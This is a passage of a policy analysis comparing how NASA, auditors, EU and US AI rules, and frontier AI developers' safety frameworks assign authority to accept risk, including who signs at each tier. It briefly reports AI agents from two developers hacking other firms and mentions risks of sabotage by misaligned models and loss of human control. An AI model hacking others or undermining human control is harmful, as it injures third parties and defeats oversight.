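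NASA had these rules when it launched two astronauts on Boeing's Starliner capsule on 5 June 2024 for a mission planned to last eight to 14 days. After trouble with the propulsion system in orbit, NASA kept the astronauts on the space station and brought the capsule back empty that September, although Boeing had argued that it was safe enough to carry them. The capsule landed safely, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip, but NASA could not have known that when it refused the risk. Such refusals seldom become public, and this one shows that NASA's process can lead it to refuse a risk that a major contractor wants it to accept.

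The decision to launch Starliner with a crew looks worse, because an independent team found hardware failures, gaps in qualification and cultural problems (*NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). NASA declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious class. Qualification shows that hardware can cope with flight conditions, so gaps in it are a fault of the assessment. A second technical signature doesn't help much if both signatories rely on the same incomplete tests.

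In a statement reproduced in Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*, NASA admits that "while Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it". NASA's rules call for a single accountable individual, but the statement attributes the acceptance to the whole agency.

### Does a name on the form change the decision?

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed many psychology experiments on accountability, mostly with students. People thought more carefully when they knew in advance that they would have to justify a judgement to a well-informed audience whose opinion they did not know. If they knew what the audience wanted to hear, they tended to move towards it. If they had already committed themselves, they mostly looked for reasons they had been right.

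Thiokol's managers knew what their customer wanted to hear. A Program Manager who signs the day before a test, for a boss who wants it to go ahead, is in much the same position. This evidence suggests that a signature works best when the signatory gets involved early and expects questions from someone with no stake in the answer.

It also seems to matter whether people have to answer for how they decided or for the result. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw asked students to decide how much more money to put into a product that was doing badly. Students who expected to be judged on how they decided were less inclined to keep spending than those who expected to be judged on the result. Accident inquiries judge signatories mostly after a bad result, which may be the less useful kind of pressure.

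Company audits come closer to a field test. The UK began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report by name, where before only the firm had signed. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found higher fees afterwards, but also signs of better audits, including more reports with formal reservations. The change coincided with the financial crisis, which may itself have made auditors more cautious. The US later required firms to disclose the partner's name, and *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) found little sign of improvement. US partners did not have to sign personally, so the two rules are not quite comparable.

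Later experiments failed to reproduce a popular 2012 finding by Shu and colleagues that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. The journal retracted their paper in 2021 after other researchers found fabricated data in it.

None of these studies compares junior with senior signatories. A direct test would randomly assign similar risks to a project manager or an executive, then compare how often each refused the risk or paid for another safeguard. Without a test like this, the case for seniority rests on plausible arguments and mixed evidence from a few accidents.

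### Acceptances that nobody investigates

Acceptances that turn out well are rarely investigated, so published inquiries mostly cover failures. This would be true even if tiers led to a sensible decision 99 times in 100. Inquiries can show how a scheme fails, but not how often it fails or whether organisations without one do worse.

The 45 closed Osprey assessments would make a fairer sample than the crashes. A reviewer could check what the signatories knew, whether the safeguards worked and how many of the accepted risks later caused harm. The review would still miss some of the benefit of requiring signatures, because a risk leaves no signed acceptance if a manager chooses to fix the part rather than defend it to an executive. A few of the 29 safety risks that NAVAIR says it has eliminated on the Osprey over 20 years may have been removed for this reason.

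## What do laws and codes require of AI developers?

Laws and codes for advanced AI mostly leave developers to decide who may accept a risk. The European Union's code of practice, the most demanding, requires companies that sign it to set acceptance criteria, justify in writing each decision to proceed, and assign responsibility for managing risk, but they choose who approves. ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard, requires a manager to approve the residual risk. Neither the code, the standard, nor the US laws require a more senior person to approve a larger risk.

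### A rule for stopping

The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most advanced general-purpose models extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments that a provider can follow to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement by the drafting chairs, who expected only 5 to 15 providers to have these duties.

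For each systemic risk, a developer that signs the Code must normally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. Reaching a tier triggers stronger safeguards but does not determine who may accept the risk. The developer must explain how the tiers ensure that each risk and the model's overall risk are acceptable. MIL-STD-882E has no such requirement for overall risk, and this omission mattered for the Osprey.

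The developer must also add a safety margin for anything that could make its assessment too optimistic. Suppose it sets a tier at 20 of 40 simulated break-ins into computer networks, and its model completes 16. Staff think better prompting could add three and planned updates two more. This margin brings the total to 21, so the developer must treat the model as having reached the tier.

The margin pushes developers towards the pessimistic end of an uncertain range, which MIL-STD-882E does not do. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a developer could choose a margin of three extra break-ins instead of five and stay below the tier.

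A developer may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. Unlike the military system, the Code does not allow any executive, however senior, to accept a risk that fails the criteria.

But the developer writes those criteria and can loosen them, just as the saw maker could raise its injury limit. The Code makes such a change easier to spot. The developer must record how and why it changed its rules, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the update. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act on these models.

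### What goes in the Model Report?

The developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report must contain a detailed justification for treating the systemic risks as acceptable, including the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the developer decided to proceed and whether governments or outside evaluators influenced the decision. The developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must still give its reasons for proceeding by the time of release.

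The Model Report covers evidence and the events that reopen the decision more thoroughly than the parcel company's record for its coding agent, but it does not require developers to record dissent or name whoever accepted the risk. A developer could name that person when describing how it made the decision, but writing "our release committee reviewed the evidence" would probably be enough to comply.

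Developers must update the report if something materially undermines the justification. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The six-month rule works like a review date, since the acceptance doesn't lapse automatically if the update is late.

They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk process and show them to the AI Office on request. They may wait for the request before compiling this material, so the Office might see a file put together long after the decisions.

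In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers still decide what counts as an adequate justification. For example, if a model refuses a dangerous task during a test, the developer has to choose whether to count the model as able to do it. Assuming that it can is the cautious option, but nothing obliges the developer to present this as a choice. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the steps at which developers make such judgements, so that it can compare them.

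*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, makes a related complaint that there is little visibility into how developers escalate worrying findings about biological risks, before or after release. An authority tier is a kind of escalation rule, so the AI Office may find it hard to tell whether a developer has one.

### Four responsibilities, and nobody to sign

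The Code divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. A developer can allocate them in its own way, but the Code presumes that it has complied if it uses roughly this arrangement:

| Responsibility | Main task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee the company's processes for managing risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
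| Support and monitoring | Support and monitor the processes, and carry out risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board or another independent body whether the processes are adequate | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside auditors as appropriate |

None of the four expressly includes the authority to accept a risk. Ownership comes closest, but the Code, like ISO 31000, doesn't make clear whether a risk owner may accept the risk. A head of research could own the risk, run the project that creates it and approve the release. NIST's rules for federal computer systems prevent this by barring a system's owner from authorising it.

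The executive in charge of support and monitoring resembles a bank's head of validation and is independent enough to disagree. But the Code does not require this executive's agreement, so the head of research could hear the objection and proceed anyway.

The Code does not appear to require more senior sign-off for larger risks, though some passages might suggest it. One allows a "cascading responsibility structure", in which executives give lower-level duties to managers, but these duties are divided according to research fields, products and the complexity of the organisation, not the size of the risk. The Code's introduction also calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, but this applies mainly to the detail in documents and reports.

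The Code's glossary provides the best argument for an approval ladder, in which higher risk tiers need more senior approval. It says a Model Report is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The Code therefore assumes that somebody approves the report, but a company could either require board approval for the highest tier or let one vice-president approve every report.

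The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a study of how to read these provisions. It concentrates on the measure that defines the four responsibilities, "because the need for clarification is greatest here", and offers a checklist based on practice in other safety-critical industries. The checklist may encourage clearer rules on approval, but it is a recommendation and does not change the Code.

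### How binding is the Code?

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the Act reserves the presumption of compliance for official harmonised standards, and Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's objectives that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Martino Lena's description of signing as a way to create that presumption is therefore too strong. The practical benefit of signing is that the European Commission concentrates on whether the company is keeping to the Code. GovAI notes that the Code also informs how the Commission judges companies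 that did not sign.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The EU had recently postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the delay did not affect these powers.

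The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disputed whether the Act covered this.

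By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. None of the questions Uuk describes was about who had accepted the risk. Uuk also reports that campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

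### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and "implement, and comply with" it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the framework must cover, among other things, thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and a review of assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

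These thresholds concern what a model can do but do not set how much risk is tolerable once safeguards are in place, so SB 53 does not require a full acceptance criterion. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to cover "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its processes. A developer could meet this requirement by describing a committee without naming a responsible person.

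Before releasing a model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For models in internal use, the developer sends the state a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the state in writing. The EU's Model Report has to explain why the developer thought the remaining risk was worth taking, but a summary of results can leave this out.

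The duty to comply with these documents may matter more than their contents. SB 53 does not require more senior people to approve larger risks, but it could make a developer's voluntary commitment to do so binding. If a developer's framework promised that the board would approve the largest risks, and a vice-president approved one instead, California could presumably take action.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended version is less strict and largely follows SB 53.

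The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require the developers it covers to publish a framework that describes their internal governance and how they review risks before deployment. Amendments removed the Act's ban on unreasonable risks, which was the closest thing to an acceptance criterion in either state's law.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

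Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

A safety team or an auditor may discover that a risk is larger than an executive believed, but neither has to be the one who accepts it. The new standards for internal controls could specify who does. In finance, such controls often limit how much money each grade of manager may approve, and the standards could set similar limits on the risk each grade may accept.

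### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It recommends that organisations set their own risk tolerance, decide whether a system should go ahead, and document the residual risks to buyers and users. It also recommends that executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risks. The framework is looser than NIST's process for federal computer systems, in which a single official must authorise each system.

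The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) adapts the framework to the kind of model frontier developers build. Its suggested reporting lines are more definite. Whatever the size of the risk, the research team reports to the chief executive, and the risk team reports to the board or its risk committee.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and outside bodies can certify companies against it. A company that follows it must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and must get approval from "designated management" to accept the residual risks. The company designates these managers and could designate the same one for every risk. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, requires that approval from the risk owner instead.

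Both texts have some influence in California because SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover national and international standards. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* mentions the two texts as examples of such standards.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Acceptance criterion | Written justification | Responsible person | Rank rises with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
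| EU Code | Voluntary, but the AI Office checks those who sign | Yes, set by the developer | Yes, for the AI Office | Four responsibilities, but no stated acceptance authority | No |
| SB 53 | In force | Only thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Only summaries of assessments | None named | No |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | None named | No |
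| White House accord | Voluntary, with control standards still to come | None announced | None announced | Safety teams and outside auditors | None announced |
| NIST AI framework | Voluntary | Recommends a risk tolerance | Recommends documenting residual risks | Executive leaders | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification available | Yes, set by the company | Reasons for the chosen controls | Designated management, who approve the residual risk | No |

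## Do frontier developers' rules tie the signatory's seniority to the severity of the risk?

Mostly they don't. Frontier developers sort models into levels by how dangerous they could be and require stronger safeguards at higher levels, but the same person or group usually accepts the remaining risk at every level. NVIDIA is the clearest exception, requiring a business unit leader's approval at the second-highest risk score and an independent committee's at the highest. Anthropic requires its board and a separate trust to approve some decisions, but this depends on the kind of argument it uses to justify a risk, not on the risk's severity.

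### Three developers on the same points

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing the most severe risks from their models. Twelve developers have published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the risks the company considers most serious. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April, and the company still listed that version as the latest in July.

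| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group, from reports on capabilities and safeguards | Unnamed staff, with outside experts "as needed" |
| Who advises | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
| Who accepts the risk | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or a person the CEO designates | "The appropriate governance function" |
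| Who can overrule them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can refuse approval in one kind of case | The board can reverse a decision | Not specified |
| May a delegate sign? | No provision for it | Yes | Not specified |
| What moves the decision higher | An argument that relies heavily on marginal risk | Nothing automatic, but a board committee may review any decision | Unspecified "escalation procedures" |

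The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an oversight body outside Anthropic's board. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member whose job is to carry out the policy.

### What a Risk Report must contain

Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now publishes ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone, and less demanding plans for itself. In place of the old promise, it must explain in a Risk Report why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

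Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one covers all its public models, along with any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than those in earlier reports. It must contain:

- **Threats.** Anthropic explains how it chose the catastrophic risks to assess. They must include chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research that speeds up AI development dramatically.
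- **Evidence.** This covers each model's capabilities and behaviour, with test results.
- **Safeguards.** The report describes those in place and discusses how well they work.
- **Remaining risk.** Anthropic analyses the absolute risk from each threat, meaning what is left after safeguards without any comparison to competitors, and then assesses the risk overall.
- **Benefits.** Anthropic explains whether, and why, it believes they justify the risks.
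- **Plans.** These cover further monitoring and safeguards.
- **A look back.** Anthropic reports notable changes to its safeguards, goals it missed, and whether decisions to use new models internally between reports still look reasonable.

These requirements cover the benefits and the total risk, which many acceptance records leave out. The duty to review earlier decisions is also useful, since a signatory who expects to discuss a decision again in six months has some reason to get it right. But the policy does not require a section on dissent or on options that the company rejected. Internal critics' comments go to the two signatories, and afterwards to the board and the trust, but Anthropic does not have to publish them.

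At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and the company must investigate. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. The trust can also demand a review, a power it gained in April 2026, according to Anthropic's public history of the policy (2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but points out that they still depend largely on what the company reports about itself.

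### An argument that goes to the board

Normally, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. They then send the report and their decision to the board and the trust, whose agreement is not required.

Anthropic does not say what happens if the CEO and the officer disagree. If both must approve, the officer has a veto much like a military user representative's. But a user representative must be at the same level as the person accepting the risk, while Anthropic sets no rank for its officer, so the CEO may be able to dismiss them.

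The board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' systems already impose.

Suppose one report puts the chance that Anthropic's models will contribute to a catastrophe at 1 in 500 a year, and argues that medical and scientific benefits justify this risk. The CEO and the officer can approve that report. Another report puts the chance at 1 in 5,000, but its main argument is that competitors' models are just as dangerous and Anthropic's add little risk. The board and the trust have to approve the second report, although the absolute risk it estimates is a tenth as large.

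The second argument deserves suspicion because any company can use it as long as one competitor is careless. If every company does, they can all lower their standards without anyone's marginal risk looking large. Requiring approval from people outside the competition is a sensible precaution.

The trigger is also partly connected to severity. The policy's provisions on marginal risk are meant for times when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, so the marginal-risk argument should mostly come up when the danger is serious. But when the company justifies a severe risk by benefits alone, the decision stays with the two executives.

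The wording leaves room for judgement too. If a case rests "partly" on marginal risk in those conditions, the report must compare competitors' models and safeguards with Anthropic's, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The extra approval is required only if marginal risk plays a "major" role in the case. Anthropic doesn't define "major", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The officer is one of the two ordinary signatories, and so helps decide whether those two signatures are enough. The board and the trust receive the report either way, so they could still object later.

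Anthropic also ties the approval to the Risk Report, which does not come out with every new model. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of its risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant releases, but the policy does not specify whether the board and the trust must approve a separate analysis that relies on marginal risk. Reports can be six months apart, so this omission could affect the company's most capable model.

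### OpenAI's leadership can decide alone

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets tiers of risk but no matching tiers of authority. It has three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. In the cyber category, a tier 1 model may give some material help with known methods of attack. A tier 2 model can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, but has not set tiers for it.

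Before accepting a residual risk, OpenAI reviews these tiers and adds safety margins. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, it does not release the model without further safeguards. Otherwise, the model "may be approved", and the company records why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification.

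That phrase leaves out who approves. OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of deployment governance. When it announced the newer document, OpenAI described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

Appendix B is much clearer. It makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks", and defines leadership as the CEO or someone the CEO designates. Few developers write so directly about accepting risk.

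OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence first. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. The group only advises, and its agreement is not required. The leadership can reject its recommendation or decide without consulting it, and OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

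The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership can reappoint them. A member who opposes a launch the CEO favours may be hoping for reappointment soon afterwards. US bank regulators would probably ask whether such a member had enough independence and influence to mount an effective challenge.

OpenAI sets no minimum rank for the CEO's delegate and reserves no class of risk for the CEO. The CEO could create a tiered system by keeping the largest risks and letting a vice-president accept the rest, but could also delegate the largest risks and keep the smaller ones. NIST, by contrast, lets an official delegate the preparation of a federal authorisation but not the acceptance of the risk.

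Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the same signatory for both of the framework's capability thresholds, High and Critical, although the required safeguards are much stricter for Critical models. A High model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release. Critical models also need them during development, and the April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards.

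If a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI can fast-track a report. The advisory group then handles it urgently, and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. This speeds up the advice but does not send the decision to anyone more senior.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. No risk level triggers such a review automatically. A reversal works reasonably well when a model runs on OpenAI's own servers, because the company can switch it off. It has little effect after a company has released a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because other people will have copies. In that case, the board's only useful control is prior approval.

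OpenAI's two documents also cover different risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, but included harmful manipulation in the *Frontier Governance Framework* a year later. The advisory group's duties in Appendix B concern the tracked categories, so it is unclear whether the group must assess a manipulation risk before the leadership accepts it. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but the company does not say that they can approve or block a release.

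### Google's unnamed approver

Google DeepMind has a separate step called a "risk acceptance determination", which depends on two kinds of capability threshold. A model at a Tracked Capability Level could pose a risk of significant harm without safeguards, and at a Critical Capability Level the harm could be severe.

If a model reaches neither threshold, Google treats its risk as acceptable, so no official has to accept the risk for that model. This saves time, but the result depends entirely on the tests that showed the model to be below the thresholds.

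If a model reaches either kind of level, Google releases it only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. A Critical level requires more evidence, in the form of a safety case, but the approver is described in the same words at both levels. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its critical levels identify threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance". That could include a more senior approver, but the current framework does not name one.

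Whether Google requires approval also depends on where it uses the model. If the danger is that outsiders could misuse the model, for example to build a biological weapon, only external release requires approval. If the danger comes from automated AI research or a model that might undermine human control, high-risk internal use requires it too. This makes sense because such a model could do damage before any customer sees it.

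In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the GovAI team criticises the framework's short governance section for not establishing who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Google gives slightly more detail in an update on its responsible AI work (Google, 2026). Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and is probably the unnamed governance function or part of it. A separate AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet. If the forum had to refer the most severe risks to the council, Google would have an authority tier. But Google says only that the council complements its launch forums, which it could do just by holding occasional discussions.

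### The same argument at three companies

All three developers allow comparisons with competitors to affect how much risk they take, but they control the argument differently.

At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve the decision if other developers' conduct plays a major role in it. OpenAI may relax its safeguards without board approval if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind treats the existence of similarly capable models with few safeguards as one of several factors in assessing misuse, and does not require a more senior approver or an announcement.

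OpenAI's public notice gives outsiders a chance to check whether the competitor's model is as dangerous as OpenAI believes. Anthropic's approval comes from people with more power to stop the decision, but they may know little about the competitor beyond what the executives tell them. The two controls would work well together.

Anthropic has also promised to delay as needed if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay must last until Anthropic can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. During the delay, even the board and the trust could not approve a weaker argument under the policy, although the board could change the policy after consulting the trust.

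### NVIDIA's ladder and the other developers

NVIDIA mainly sells AI chips but also publishes models. Under its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (March 2025 version), each model gets a risk score, and higher scores bring closer scrutiny and stricter limits on development and use. For a model scored MR4, staff should complete a detailed risk assessment and get the business unit leader's approval. For a model scored MR5, the highest score, an independent committee such as the company's AI ethics committee should approve the assessment.

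This is the nearest equivalent to the US military scheme, since the rating determines who signs. It has a similar weakness, because a business unit leader who wants to release a model quickly has a reason to argue for MR4, which lets the leader approve it without the committee.

The committee's members might also rank below the business unit leader, so the step from MR4 to MR5 may add more independence than rank. That could be better for a company whose unit leaders have sales targets. But it moves the decision from a named office to a group, which NASA's rules forbid because they require one accountable individual. NVIDIA also describes the arrangement loosely, as something it can "broadly" group into categories, with approvals that "should" happen at the top score.

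Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, leaves the final decision on release to "Executive Officers (or their delegates)". The officers can therefore delegate the decision to someone more junior. As at OpenAI, the signatory's rank could vary without any change in the rules.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the arrangements at several other companies:

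- Amazon's evaluators must report to "senior leadership" any result above a critical capability threshold. The report goes to the senior vice-president for the team developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel.
- Meta refers to a specific leadership team.
- xAI is vague about how it decides whether to go ahead.
- Naver, a South Korean company, gives the final decision to "the board (or the risk management committee)".
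- G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board of four people: two senior officials for responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the company's general counsel.
- Cohere's CEO delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist.

Amazon comes closest to tying seniority to severity, because more senior people receive a report when a model crosses a threshold. But they don't have to sign it, and one of the three recipients runs the team that built the model. Naver has the most senior signatory, but its rule sends every decision to the board regardless of the risk.

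Stelling and colleagues scored no frameworks from Chinese companies. They list 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI among the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not made the promise or published a framework.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria cover finding, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process, with the four areas weighted equally. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another for the other three areas, and two more reviewed all the scores.

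Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any developer had made on each criterion would have scored 54%. On governance alone, the median was 20% and such a company would have scored 75%, the largest gap of the four areas. Governance may be easier to copy, since banks have had risk committees for decades, while nobody has a mature way to measure the chance that an AI model will help cause a pandemic.

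Most companies scored poorly on naming risk owners. Microsoft scored 75% because it delegates responsibility to designated senior executives. NVIDIA and Anthropic each scored 50%, and the other nine scored 25% or less.

They did much better on rules for deciding whether to proceed. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50%, and Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each reached 75%. Stelling and colleagues credit these six with clear criteria, including who decides and on what basis. But they also say in their summary that it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto over major steps such as pausing development. Both can be true if a company explains how it decides on releases but leaves the decision to stop to somebody's discretion.

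The study's scores don't show whether a larger risk needs a more senior signature, because the study had no separate criterion for this. NVIDIA scored only 23% for governance despite its tiered approval rules. Scores for escalation mostly reflect plans for responding to incidents. NVIDIA got 75% on that criterion for its safety drills.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies had made commitments, not how good the commitments were, and looked only at the published frameworks. Google DeepMind's 12% for governance therefore excludes the Launch Review forum, which Google describes in a different document. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. G42 came third overall and scored 90% for its risk committee, though readers can check for favouritism in the published reasons for each score.

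Several of the texts have changed. During the study, xAI replaced its February 2025 draft with a final version that removed specific capability thresholds and often changed "would" to "may", which lowered its scores on escalation and outside review. Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to 3.0 in the same period and has since published 3.1. That version adds the governance section but still names no approver, so rescoring would probably not raise the company's low governance score much.

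Anthropic has changed its rules the most since the study, which scored version 2.2 from May 2025. Under that version, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer already made the decision and informed the board and the trust. Stelling and colleagues don't mention any right of the board or the trust to approve a release. The power both bodies now have to approve cases that rely on marginal risk is therefore probably an improvement in governance, but it came as the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI has kept the version that the study scored and added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does not change who accepts the risk.

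### Which tiers do the developers have?

A model can cross a capability threshold and get much stronger safeguards while the same executive signs for it. Words such as "tier" and "level" make it easy to confuse these thresholds with levels of signing authority. Capability is a poor guide to residual risk. A model that could help to design a dangerous virus may leave little risk if only 20 vetted scientists can use it, while a weaker model that anyone can download may leave more. A rule that sent all highly capable models to the board would therefore differ from the military rule, which ranks the risk that remains after safeguards.

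In the table, the entries on capabilities and safeguards for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI follow the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored.

| Developer | Tiers of capability | Tiers of safeguards | Tiers of signing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four thresholds, for weapons (two), sabotage and automated research | Different plans for each threshold | Partial: the board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
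| OpenAI | High and Critical, plus three risk tiers in the newer framework | Before release at High, and during development too at Critical | None: the CEO or a delegate accepts every risk |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked and Critical levels | A safety case and a recommended security level at Critical | None named |
| NVIDIA | Risk scores up to MR5 | Stricter limits at higher scores | Yes: a business unit leader at MR4, an independent committee at MR5 |
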